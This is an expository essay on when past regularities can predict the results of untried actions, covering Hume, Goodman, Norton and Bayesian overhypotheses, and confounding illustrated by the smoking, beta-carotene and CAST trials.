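# When past regularity can stand in for an experiment, and when it cannot

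## What does it mean to know what an action will do without trying it?

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People rely on it whenever they predict the result of an action they have not taken. A walker keeps off thin ice without first falling through it. A doctor sometimes gives a child a drug that has been tested only in adults, and expects it to work. Some of these predictions are almost certain to be right, while others fail badly even though the record behind them looked just as long. Philosophers have argued about induction since antiquity. More recently, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically when a trial is worth running.

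A *regularity* is a pattern that has held in every case, or nearly every case, observed so far. An *experiment* is deliberately doing something to see what follows, rather than watching what happens anyway. In observational data, according to *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018), the learner does not control the action they want to understand. For example, hospital files may show how patients on a certain drug fared, but the patients and their doctors decided who took it. An *agent* is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a ministry or a computer program, and an *untried action* is one whose results the agent has not observed.

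### Continuing a pattern and breaking it

It is easy to confuse whether a regularity will continue with what would follow from an action that appears nowhere in the record. A baker who has charged the same price for years can ask whether next week's sales will resemble last week's, or what would happen if the price doubled.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses the example of doubling a price to distinguish "seeing" from "doing". Sales data alone cannot show what doubling the price would do, because customers may react differently from the way they did when prices rose before. Pearl allows an exception if market conditions exactly match those of an earlier time when the price was that high. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that somebody observes x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability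 of y given that somebody intervenes to set x. Passive observation alone cannot establish the second probability, however large the data set. An experiment can, and observation sometimes can too when combined with assumptions about what causes what.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example from road safety. Teenage drivers have more accidents than older ones, and an insurer can safely use that fact to forecast next year's claims. That doesn't mean raising the driving age would prevent those accidents. If they come from inexperience rather than youth, beginners will still have them, but at an older age.

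Forecasting the claims relies on the assumption that next year will resemble the years on file. Forecasting the effect of a new law relies on that assumption and others, so the doubt about whether patterns continue comes first.

### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Hume starts from causes. Adam, newly created and with perfect powers of reasoning, could not have worked out from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would suffocate him. Going under water was for Adam an untried action, and no amount of thought about the look of water would have revealed the result. Only experience teaches what causes what. (Hume often calls such experience "experiment", even where nobody set out to test anything.)

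Bread that looks a certain way has nourished people so far. To conclude that the next loaf like it will nourish them too, a person must also assume, roughly, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because it could fail without contradiction. Anyone can coherently imagine, for example, that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes it, so the proof would be circular. Hume concludes that people infer the next case from past ones by custom, a habit of mind. A small child who has touched a candle flame avoids candles afterwards without having found an argument for the principle.

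Hume did not recommend acting on this doubt. He writes, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", and asks only for the foundation of the inference. His doubt is also more specific than the complaint that inductive predictions sometimes fail. Norton (2020), in *The Problem of Induction*, separates the circularity problem from that complaint and from John Stuart Mill's puzzle about why a single instance sometimes suffices where many do not. The distinction matters because Hume's argument applies equally to every prediction. It gives no more reason to distrust a new drug than to distrust tomorrow's sunrise, so it cannot help anyone choose which prediction to trust. It does establish that every such choice rests on some assumption that the observations did not supply.

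According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century read Hume as having a "problem" of induction. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) did much to make it a standard topic and added its best-known illustration. Domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them, but the man who has fed a chicken every day of its life eventually wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

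Russell uses the story to separate the fact that repetition *causes* animals and people to expect more of the same from the question of whether it gives them any *good reason* to. His answer, in the chapter *On Induction*, is a principle that people must accept on its own merits or else give up all expectations about the future. According to the principle, the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. With enough cases, the probability comes as close to certainty as one likes but never reaches it, and Russell cites the chicken as the reason.

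On Russell's account, the chicken did not obviously reason badly, because probability is always relative to the evidence in hand. Someone who has seen a great many white swans, and has no other relevant evidence, may soundly judge it probable that all swans are white, even though black swans exist. Someone who also knows that colour varies a good deal within many animal species should be more careful. The chicken had no such further evidence. Every feeding fitted the hypothesis that the man keeps chickens fed indefinitely, but it fitted equally well the hypothesis that he fattens them for the table. The two hypotheses predicted the same thing up to the last morning, so a longer life would only have given the chicken more of the same evidence.

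### Why a thousand observations can leave the odds unchanged

Probability theory makes the chicken's difficulty exact. Suppose an agent is weighing two rival hypotheses, A and B. The agent's *prior* is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing some piece of evidence; the *posterior* is the probability it gives to each afterwards. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, connects them. For two hypotheses and evidence e, it reads:

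$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The left fraction is the posterior odds, and the last is the prior odds. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that evidence affects the comparison through the likelihood ratio and "in no other way".

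Suppose a family has two wells but has only ever drawn from the near one. Hypothesis A is that both wells are sound. Hypothesis B is that the near well is sound and the far well is fouled. The family's prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of A, so they give the far well a 90% probability of being sound. Under either hypothesis, the near well gives clear water on 99 mornings out of 100.

The family draws a bucket from the near well and the water is clear. This result had a probability of 0.99 under both A and B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1, and the odds remain 9 to 1. A cloudy bucket would also have left the odds unchanged, since its ratio is 0.01/0.01. If each morning is independent of the others under both hypotheses, the ratios for separate mornings multiply, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand mornings.

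The same buckets can be strong evidence on a different question, such as whether the near well goes cloudy on one morning in a hundred or on one in ten. A hundred clear mornings in a row favour the lower rate by a factor of (0.99/0.90) to the power of 100, or nearly fourteen thousand. The family has learned a great deal about whether the near well will go on giving good water, but it has learned nothing about the far well and may mistakenly become more confident about that one too.

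Real wells on one farm often share their groundwater, so good water in one is some reason to expect good water in the other. A third hypothesis adds this to the example. Suppose the family starts by giving 50% to the hypothesis that the groundwater is foul and both wells are always cloudy, 45% to both wells being sound, and 5% to the far well alone being fouled. The first clear bucket from the near well rules out foul groundwater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the next step as rescaling, in which the probabilities of the surviving hypotheses grow by a common factor until they sum to one, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. So 45% and 5% become 90% and 10%, and one bucket from the near well has doubled the probability that the far well is sound. The next thousand clear buckets don't change that probability, because both remaining hypotheses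 predict them. Evidence about a familiar action can therefore bear on an untried one, but only by eliminating hypotheses that are also wrong about the familiar action.

A single test of the far well itself is stronger evidence about its water than the thousand buckets, because the result depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a paper strip turns red 95% of the time in fouled water and 5% of the time in sound water. If it turns red, the odds that the water is sound fall from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%. If it does not, they rise to 171:1, a probability above 99%. The amount of evidence matters less than whether it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Such evidence need not come from an experiment. If a neighbour's cattle have drunk from the far well all summer, the family can learn about the water by looking at whether the cattle are healthy.

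Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, derive a minimum worst-case error about interventions for any method that learns by observation alone. A causal model formally describes which variables influence which. Some combinations of values may never occur unless somebody intervenes, and models that differ only about those combinations fit the observations equally well. The minimum error depends on which combinations have appeared in the data, so seeing the same ones more often does not lower it.

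Bayes' rule does not answer Hume's question. If a field researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all black, the rules of probability do not determine whether the researcher should become more confident that the next one will be black. Hanti Lin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that confidence rises under some consistent priors and falls under others. The assumption that Hume demanded is now part of the prior. For the near well this may do little lasting harm, because each new bucket adds evidence that will correct most starting opinions. For the far well, the family's odds are 9 to 1 after a thousand mornings only because they were 9 to 1 at the start. Bayes' rule also compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the far well has a rotten cover and the real risk is falling in, neither A nor B includes that risk.

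### When the agent's choices decide what it sees

The family is ignorant partly because of how it chooses to act. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take after each possible history of actions and results. "Draw from the near well every morning" is a policy, and so is "draw from the near well until it goes cloudy twice in one week, then test the far one". As long as the family always uses the near well, no bucket will help it distinguish between the hypotheses, so their odds will not change. An agent can remain in that position permanently if it has a dogmatic prior, meaning it is so sure that departing from its policy would be disastrous that it never tests the belief.

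*Exploration* is taking an action partly to learn from it. Testing the far well takes a walk and a paper strip today. The benefit, if there is one, comes later, perhaps in a dry summer when the near well runs low. How much a later benefit counts depends on the agent's patience, usually measured by the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each period of delay. A reward of 100 that arrives ten periods from now counts as about 35 today with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 90 with a factor of 0.99. So two agents with the same prior and evidence, but whose discount factors differ, may reasonably disagree about whether a test is worth making.

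Sometimes nobody would think of running a trial. Russell lists, among the expectations that depend on induction, that we shall fall if we throw ourselves off the roof. Hardly anyone who expects this has tried it. The expectation rests on countless observations of other falling bodies and, behind them, on the laws of motion and gravitation, which also explain why balloons rise. Drinking from the far well is also an untried action, with a long record of safe drinking nearby. But a family that relied on that record would take the same one-in-ten risk after a thousand mornings as after the first, so something other than the record's length must justify skipping the trial.

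## Why is one trial sometimes enough and a thousand observations sometimes not?

When a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, other chemists expect every further sample to behave the same way, even if the report rests on a single experiment. They ask for a repeat only if they doubt that the chemist did the work properly. By contrast, people had seen only black crows throughout recorded history, yet they would still believe a reliable witness who reported catching a grey one in an unexplored region. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843) asks why one instance is enough to establish a conclusion about the substance when no number of instances is enough to establish one about crows. Hume's doubt about induction cannot explain the difference, because it applies equally to both conclusions.

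Mill answers with another pair of cases. For centuries Europeans had never seen a black swan or a man whose head grew beneath his shoulders, though the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported such men. The evidence against each was about the same, but Mill thought people were right to find the swan easier to believe in, because experience had already shown that animals vary more in colour than in general build. The more uniform a class of cases has proved in past experience, the fewer instances people need before generalising about a new member of it.

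Mill adds that never having met an exception is a good reason to generalise only if people would probably have heard of exceptions, had there been any. Before Europeans reached Australia, they could not have heard about its black swans.

A reasoner still has to decide which class a case belongs to and which of its features to expect in the next one. In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on that decision.

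### Green emeralds and grue ones

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future time T, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But the second implies that any emerald not examined before T is blue. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, yet the rule "these emeralds have a feature, so all emeralds have it" supports both predictions.

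Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before T, and bleen otherwise", so for that person the definition of green would mention a time.

Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people may properly extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. He thought green is projectible mainly because people have relied on it in many earlier predictions, while nobody has relied on grue. His account describes scientific practice fairly well, but a record of past use is a weak reason for confidence about an action nobody has taken. Russell's chicken had long relied on "feeds chickens", but the true description of the man's habits, "feeds chickens until they are fat and then kills them", changes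 at a certain point, as grue does.

The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested in 1970 that green is projectible because it picks out a *natural kind*, a division that exists in nature rather than one people made up. It is hard to say in general which kinds are natural. On a common definition, a natural kind is one whose members support generalisation, so the rule "generalise only about natural kinds" amounts to "generalise where generalising works".

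### Facts that license an inference

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Chemistry textbooks rely on the first inference, but the second is very weak. The first is reliable because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

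Norton concludes that philosophers were wrong to look for a universal rule of induction. He had earlier reviewed the main attempts since Aristotle to state a rule for generalising from instances, in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002), and found none that separates strong generalisations from weak ones of the same form. According to the material theory, these attempts failed because every sound induction is justified by a fact about its own subject matter, and no universal rule could replace all those facts. Quine would restrict the rule to natural kinds, but Norton replies that scientists find out which kinds are natural by consulting their current theories, which are full of such particular facts.

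Peden, in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, describes a licence as a defeasible reason to think that the sample represents the whole population fairly closely, meaning that further information can cancel it. For example, sulfur is an element, but it comes in several forms with different melting points, so a chemist who knows this will ask which form a sample has before generalising from it.

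Marie Curie's work on radium is a good example of a strong inference from few cases. Curie treated several tons of uranium ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. In her 1903 doctoral thesis, she nevertheless stated as a general fact that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride, and Ernest Rutherford repeated the generalisation ten years later in a survey of the field. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, points out that neither needed a long run of samples, because a century of crystallography had already established which features of a crystal stay the same across samples of a salt.

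You can't reliably infer the shape of all crystals of a salt from one crystal. Table salt usually forms cubes, but it can form octahedra when urea is present. Both shapes belong to the cubic system, whose crystals have three perpendicular axes of equal length, and you can usually infer a salt's system from one crystal. It took crystallographers generations to find the right description. Even with it, the inference works for most salts but not all, because some can crystallise in more than one system.

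The obvious objection to Norton is that the licensing facts need support too. Chemists presumably know that samples of an element agree in their physical properties by generalising from elements they have studied, which requires a further licensing fact, which requires another. Norton accepts that there is a regress but denies that anybody has shown it to be harmful. Tracing it back just means listing the reasons scientists have for believing one thing after another. Norton leaves open whether it ends in plain facts of experience.

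Norton's later chapter on the problem of induction answers three versions of the objection. The first is that each licensing fact must be more general than the conclusion it supports, which leads to an infinite regress. Norton replies that support in a mature science runs in all directions, not only from the more general to the less general. The second is that the process could never have started. Norton replies that scientists adopt a licensing fact provisionally and look for evidence for it later. The third is that some chains of support are circular. Norton grants this, but thinks circularity does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the conclusions undetermined, and that scientists routinely correct either fault.

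This is more convincing for chemistry than for a decision about an unfamiliar action. Chemists can check a provisional assumption against thousands of other results, but someone who assumes that a new action will work like an old one may be able to check that only by taking the action. Norton also holds that a licensing fact justifies an inference even when the person making the inference is unaware of the fact. That may be right about logic, but someone deciding whether to skip a trial needs some evidence that the fact holds.

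### What one marble tells about a bag

Goodman described how such evidence could build up. Somebody empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. A single black marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is black, though it would have been weak evidence without the other bags. Goodman called the belief that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*, meaning a belief about which hypotheses to take seriously for each bag.

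Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) express this mathematically in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. A hierarchical Bayesian model has priors at more than one level, so the learner can use the same marbles to draw conclusions about the bag in hand and about bags in general. In a simple version with two equally common colours, the learner's prior for a bag's share of black marbles is a beta distribution, Beta(a, a), where a is a positive number. The learner expects each bag to be nearly all black or nearly all white when a is close to zero, and about half of each when a is large.

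The number a works like a memory of earlier draws, as if the learner had already taken a black marbles and a white ones from the bag. After one real draw that comes out black, the chance that the next is black too is

$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1}$$

With a = 0.05 this is 1.05/1.10, or about 0.95. With a = 10 it is 11/21, or about 0.52, hardly better than a coin toss. After n black draws in a row the chance is (a + n)/(2a + n):

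| Value of a | After 1 black draw | After 20 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The learner with a = 10 needs exactly 200 black marbles to become as confident as the learner with a = 0.05 is after one. Both follow the same rule and differ only in how uniform they expect a bag to be, so this difference in expectation is an answer to Mill's question.

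The learner can use earlier bags to infer which value of a to use. Suppose it is either 0.05 or 10, and the learner starts by thinking these equally likely. Drawing one marble from each bag doesn't help, because it is black half the time under either value, so the learner needs two from the same bag. These match with probability 0.95 if a is 0.05 and 0.52 if a is 10, so each matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of uniform bags (a = 0.05) by about 1.8. After matching pairs from ten bags, the odds are about 400 to 1. A single mixed pair would divide them by about ten.

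Kemp and colleagues let a take any positive value and let one colour be more common than the other. They also compare ways of drawing 64 marbles from uniform bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gives the learner a firm opinion about those two bags but a weak one about bags in general. Drawing two from each of 32 bags gives the strongest evidence that bags in general are uniform, while drawing one from each of 64 bags gives none. A long record can therefore be poor evidence of uniformity if it comes from very few sources or includes only one observation from each.

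Children seem to learn overhypotheses from evidence of this kind. In a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues, which Kemp and colleagues use to test their model, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with objects from four made-up categories, two objects from each. Objects in a category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The experimenters then showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to pick another of the same sort from three objects, one matching it in shape, one in texture and one in colour. The children chose the matching shape 70% of the time, and 65% of the time when the experiment was repeated, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Children do not normally favour shape in this way even at 19 months.

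A learner can know that every bag is uniform and still not know what colour the next one is. Before the first draw from a new bag, the chance of black is one half whether a is 0.05 or 10. The overhypothesis makes one trial very informative, but somebody has to carry it out. If the family with two wells has learned that well water on their land hardly changes from day to day, they could learn nearly everything about the far well's water from a single bucket, but they would have to draw it first. A chemist can skip melting the next lump of bismuth because other chemists have already tested samples of bismuth.

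Norton doubts that probability theory adds much to this kind of explanation. Curie had only a few crystals, so the result of a Bayesian calculation would depend heavily on prior probabilities that someone had to supply. It would also depend on having the right description of the crystals, and Norton thinks finding that description was most of the work. Kemp and colleagues concede part of this. Their model needs a prior at the top level, and it must already be able to classify a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour. They disagree with Norton about whether one rule of inference serves every subject once those assumptions are in place. On either account, anyone who wants to rely on a single trial should look for evidence that cases of this kind are alike.

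### How far people generalise

In 1983 the psychologists Nisbett, Krantz, Jepson and Kunda tested whether people reason this way. They asked 46 students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known island. The explorers find a rare element, floridium, which conducts electricity and burns with a green flame. They also meet a blue bird, the shreeble, which nests in a eucalyptus tree, and a man of the Barratos tribe who is brown-skinned and obese. Each student read about one, three or twenty examples of each, always with the same features. The students then estimated what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or Barratos men had each feature.

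For both features of floridium and for the tribe's skin colour, the most common answer was 100%, even among students who had read about only one example. These students' estimates were higher on average than those other students gave for the birds and for obesity after twenty examples. The number of examples clearly affected only the estimates of obesity. Estimates for the bird's colour also rose with more examples, but the rise was small and could have been due to chance.

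The reasons students gave fit this pattern. Thirty-one of them said that floridium samples would all conduct electricity because samples of an element are alike. Only five gave a similar reason for obesity, and their estimates of the share of obese men averaged 79%. The estimates of the 31 who mentioned variation within the tribe averaged 53%. Kemp and colleagues reproduced the contrast between skin colour and obesity by giving their model data on twenty imaginary tribes, each uniform in skin colour but mixed in body weight. When they then added one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model's expected share of brown-skinned people in that tribe was 0.99, compared with 0.75 for a version that could not learn from the earlier tribes.

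These results show that people adjust their generalisations to how uniform they *believe* a kind to be, but not that those beliefs are sound. Shreebles are invented, so beliefs about them can't be checked. In a 1980 study by Quattrone and Jones, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a man make a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. They generalised more readily from his choice when they thought he came from the other university, probably because they knew how varied their fellow students were. Nisbett and colleagues found a difference of about the same size at Michigan, though with fewer students it was statistically weak. They also found that students generalised more after listing the most common subjects, religions and ethnic backgrounds at the university, even though this taught them nothing about how anyone likes to wait. People who don't know how much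 a kind varies can therefore mistakenly believe that it is uniform, which is dangerous when they are deciding whether one trial is enough.

### When the new case may belong to a different kind

So far the learner has known which stack the new bag came from. Now suppose there are two stacks, a uniform one with a = 0.05 and another with a = 10, and the learner is 80% sure the new bag came from the uniform one. If the first marble is black, the chance that the next is also black is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.52, or about 0.87. Opening more bags from either stack will not raise this figure, because the remaining doubt is about which stack the new bag came from.

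The first marble does not reduce that doubt either, because it is equally likely to be black whichever stack the bag came from. A second marble would reduce it. If it matches the first, the probability that the bag is from the uniform stack rises from 80% to about 88%, and if it does not match, the probability falls to about 28%. When one trial is enough, it is because the learner already knew what kind of thing was being tested, which a single result may be unable to confirm.

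Other features of a new case can help to show which kind of category it belongs to. Kemp and colleagues gave an extended model two examples from each of four categories. In two categories the examples were solid objects with the same shape, and in the other two they were non-solid substances of the same material. The model sorted the categories into two kinds without being given the number of kinds. When it then received a single new item, it generalised by shape if the item was solid and by material if it was not. Solidity is only a clue, and it works because the solid objects in each training category happened to share a shape.

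The new case may also be of a kind the learner has never met. The extended model allows for this. With the setting Kemp and colleagues chose, a fifth category has a prior probability of one in nine of starting a new kind, before the model takes account of its features. By the hundred-and-first category, the probability has fallen to about one in two hundred. This is because each category that fits an existing kind raises the model's probability that the next one will too, which is an assumption about how orderly the world is. If the new category does start a new kind, the model returns to its original prior about uniformity, because it learns a separate value for each kind and carries nothing over.

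## When does an observed pattern predict what an intervention will do?

When a chemist picks a lump of bismuth to melt, its melting point doesn't influence the choice. Records of what people do are different, because people who take vitamins, for example, have usually chosen to, and whatever led them to do so may also affect how long they live. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both who takes an action and how things turn out, so that the two go together without one causing the other.

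Suppose half of a town's 2,000 adults are careful about their health and the other half are careless. Over ten years, 5% of the careful people and 15% of the careless people die. A vitamin pill has no effect, but 80% of the careful people take it and only 20% of the careless do. The 1,000 people who take the pill include 800 careful and 200 careless people, of whom 40 + 30 = 70 die. Among the 1,000 who don't take it, 10 + 120 = 130 die. Pill-takers die at about half the rate of everyone else, and the same gap will appear in every town like this one, however long anyone keeps records. If the council then persuades everybody to take the pill, 200 of the 2,000 will still die.

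In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the death rate among people who happen to take the pill, and P(y | do(x)) is the rate if somebody makes everyone take it. With z standing for whether a person is careful or careless,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x),\qquad P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

The rate among pill-takers is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 7%, and the rate under the council's policy is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 10%. Only the weights differ, because 80% of pill-takers are careful, compared with half the town. Anyone who has recorded z can correct the comparison using the formula for P(y | do(x)). Statisticians call this *adjusting* for z. According to *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, guidance from an American health agency, traditional adjustment methods assume that researchers know every confounder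 and have measured it properly.

Adjusting for measured differences between groups can miss other differences that affect the outcome. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, gave some of the men a placebo. According to results published in 1980, about 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their placebo capsules died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took fewer. Adjusting for forty characteristics measured at the start only narrowed the gap to roughly 16% against 26%. The placebo can hardly have saved so many lives, so the men who took it regularly must have differed from the others in ways that the forty measurements missed.

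Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, who then do worse than patients who never needed the drug. This is called confounding by indication. *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments*, a European consensus on treating bowel disease, describes it as virtually unavoidable in studies without randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, regardless of how cautious or ill a patient is, so in a large trial the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of.

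### Smoking and lung cancer

By the late 1950s, researchers in several countries had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine or ten times as often as non-smokers. *Smoking and Cancer in Poland* put the ratio at about ten. Nobody could test whether smoking was the cause by assigning people at random to smoke for thirty years. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that mathematical proof would never be possible. Korteweg held that action against smoking instead required strong signs that it was an important cause of the disease, and good reason to think that something else was very unlikely to be the main cause.

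The statistician Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment, argued in letters and articles in 1957 and 1958 that a person's genes might both create the urge to smoke and make the lungs prone to cancer. Identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more than fraternal twins did, which suggested that genes did influence smoking. If the same genes caused the cancers, persuading people to stop smoking would save nobody. Fisher smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry, but his objection was fair, because no number of further surveys linking smoking to lung cancer could answer it.

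Jerome Cornfield and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, answered it by working out how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, smokers will get lung cancer more often by a factor of

$$\frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)}$$

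As k grows, this ratio approaches p₁/p₀ but never reaches it. The gene can therefore create a ninefold difference in risk only if it is more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, however large k is. If 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers had the gene, and it multiplied the risk by 100, smokers would get lung cancer only 7.7 times as often. If 10% of non-smokers had it, it would have to multiply the risk by 81 even if every smoker had it. If more than one in nine non-smokers had it, no value of k would be large enough.

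Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that a confounder that is a times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by b can create a risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). A gene that is three times as common among smokers and triples the risk could therefore create a ratio of at most 1.8, not the nine obtained by multiplying the two strengths. If a and b are equal, both must be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold ratio, but only about 3.4 to produce a twofold one. *The impossible confounder*, a paper on COVID-19 vaccines, gives Cornfield's condition as a minimum on the product of the two strengths, which is correct but far weaker than Cornfield's own condition.

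The similarity of twins was some evidence that genes affected smoking, but there was no evidence of a gene nine times as common among smokers. The gene would also have had to explain why lung cancer had risen steeply within a few decades, much faster than a population's genes change, and why people who quit smoking got it less often than those who continued. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) later tested Fisher's idea more directly by studying Nordic pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had smoked. The smokers had about five times the lung cancer rate of their nonsmoking twins, despite having the same genes.

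Cornfield's inequality rules out weak confounders, but not errors in the records or a badly chosen comparison group, which was Korteweg's worry about the early studies. Those studies started with cancer patients and asked about their past smoking, so the result depended on the comparison group the researchers chose. Other researchers dealt with this by recording the smoking habits of people without known lung cancer and then waiting to see who developed it.

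### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

Beta-carotene is an orange pigment in carrots and many other vegetables that the body turns into vitamin A. By 1981 many studies had found that people who ate more of it got less cancer, especially lung cancer. Richard Peto, Richard Doll and colleagues reviewed the evidence that year in *Can Dietary Beta-carotene Materially Reduce Human Cancer Rates?* Doll had helped establish the danger of smoking without a randomised trial, but this time the reviewers pointed out that controlled trials could settle whether beta-carotene really protected people.

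Two large trials tested whether beta-carotene prevents lung cancer in people at high risk. The ATBC trial, which reported in 1994, enrolled 29,133 male smokers in Finland, aged 50 to 69. Each man received 20 mg of beta-carotene a day, a vitamin E pill, both or neither. After five to eight years, the researchers had found 474 lung cancers among the men who took beta-carotene and 402 among a nearly equal number who did not. The rate was 18% higher with beta-carotene (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%), and deaths from all causes were 8% higher.

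Omenn and colleagues reported similar results in 1996 from the American CARET trial, whose 18,314 participants were smokers, former smokers and workers who had breathed asbestos. Half received 30 mg of beta-carotene a day together with a form of vitamin A. Their lung cancer rate was 28% higher than in the placebo group (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%), and their death rate was 17% higher. The researchers stopped the treatment 21 months early. CARET alone could not show which substance caused the harm, but the Finnish men had taken beta-carotene without vitamin A. A third trial, in about 22,000 American doctors, few of whom smoked, found neither benefit nor harm after twelve years.

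The observed pattern held even within the ATBC trial, where men in the placebo group who started with more beta-carotene in their diet or blood later got less lung cancer. Among the same smokers, over the same years, higher beta-carotene was associated with a lower risk, but giving people beta-carotene raised it.

Confounding is much easier to believe here than with smoking. The observed differences in risk were mostly about twofold, and people who eat many vegetables differ from people who eat few in how much they smoke, what they earn and what else they eat. Some studies found larger differences. In a Chicago study from 1981, Shekelle and colleagues followed 1,954 men for 19 years, and the quarter who ate the least carotene got lung cancer seven times as often as the quarter who ate the most. But only 33 men in the study got lung cancer, including 14 in the lowest quarter and two in the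 highest, so a few cases either way would have changed the ratio greatly.

The trials also tested a different intervention from the one people in the surveys had, in effect, made. Those people had eaten carrots and greens, whereas the Finnish men took purified beta-carotene in a dose that raised its level in their blood about seventeenfold. Hardly anyone in the surveys had ever reached that level, so even a perfect correction for confounding would have shown only the effects of amounts people get by eating. The records on smoking did cover the proposed intervention, which was to stop, because millions of people had already stopped.

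### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs, expecting them to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduces deaths. Before randomisation, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). This is roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

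Each step in the doctors' reasoning was a correct observation, and the trial had confirmed that the drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. The reasoning failed because damage to the heart can cause both extra beats and death, and suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could set off fatal rhythms. A measurement that predicts an outcome in untreated patients may not predict it after a drug has changed that measurement.

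An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. Among twenty patients like those in CAST, about one or two would be expected to die within ten months on the drugs, and about one without them. Each death would have looked like a result of the heart disease the patient was already being treated for, while the doctor could see the heartbeat improve on the monitor within days.

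### Effects too large to need a trial

Some treatments work so obviously that they don't need a trial. The standard example is the parachute. Smith and Pell (2003), in a satirical article in the *British Medical Journal*, searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. People who fall from an aircraft without a parachute nearly always die, while fewer than one in 100,000 sport parachute jumps is fatal, a difference too large for any confounder to explain.

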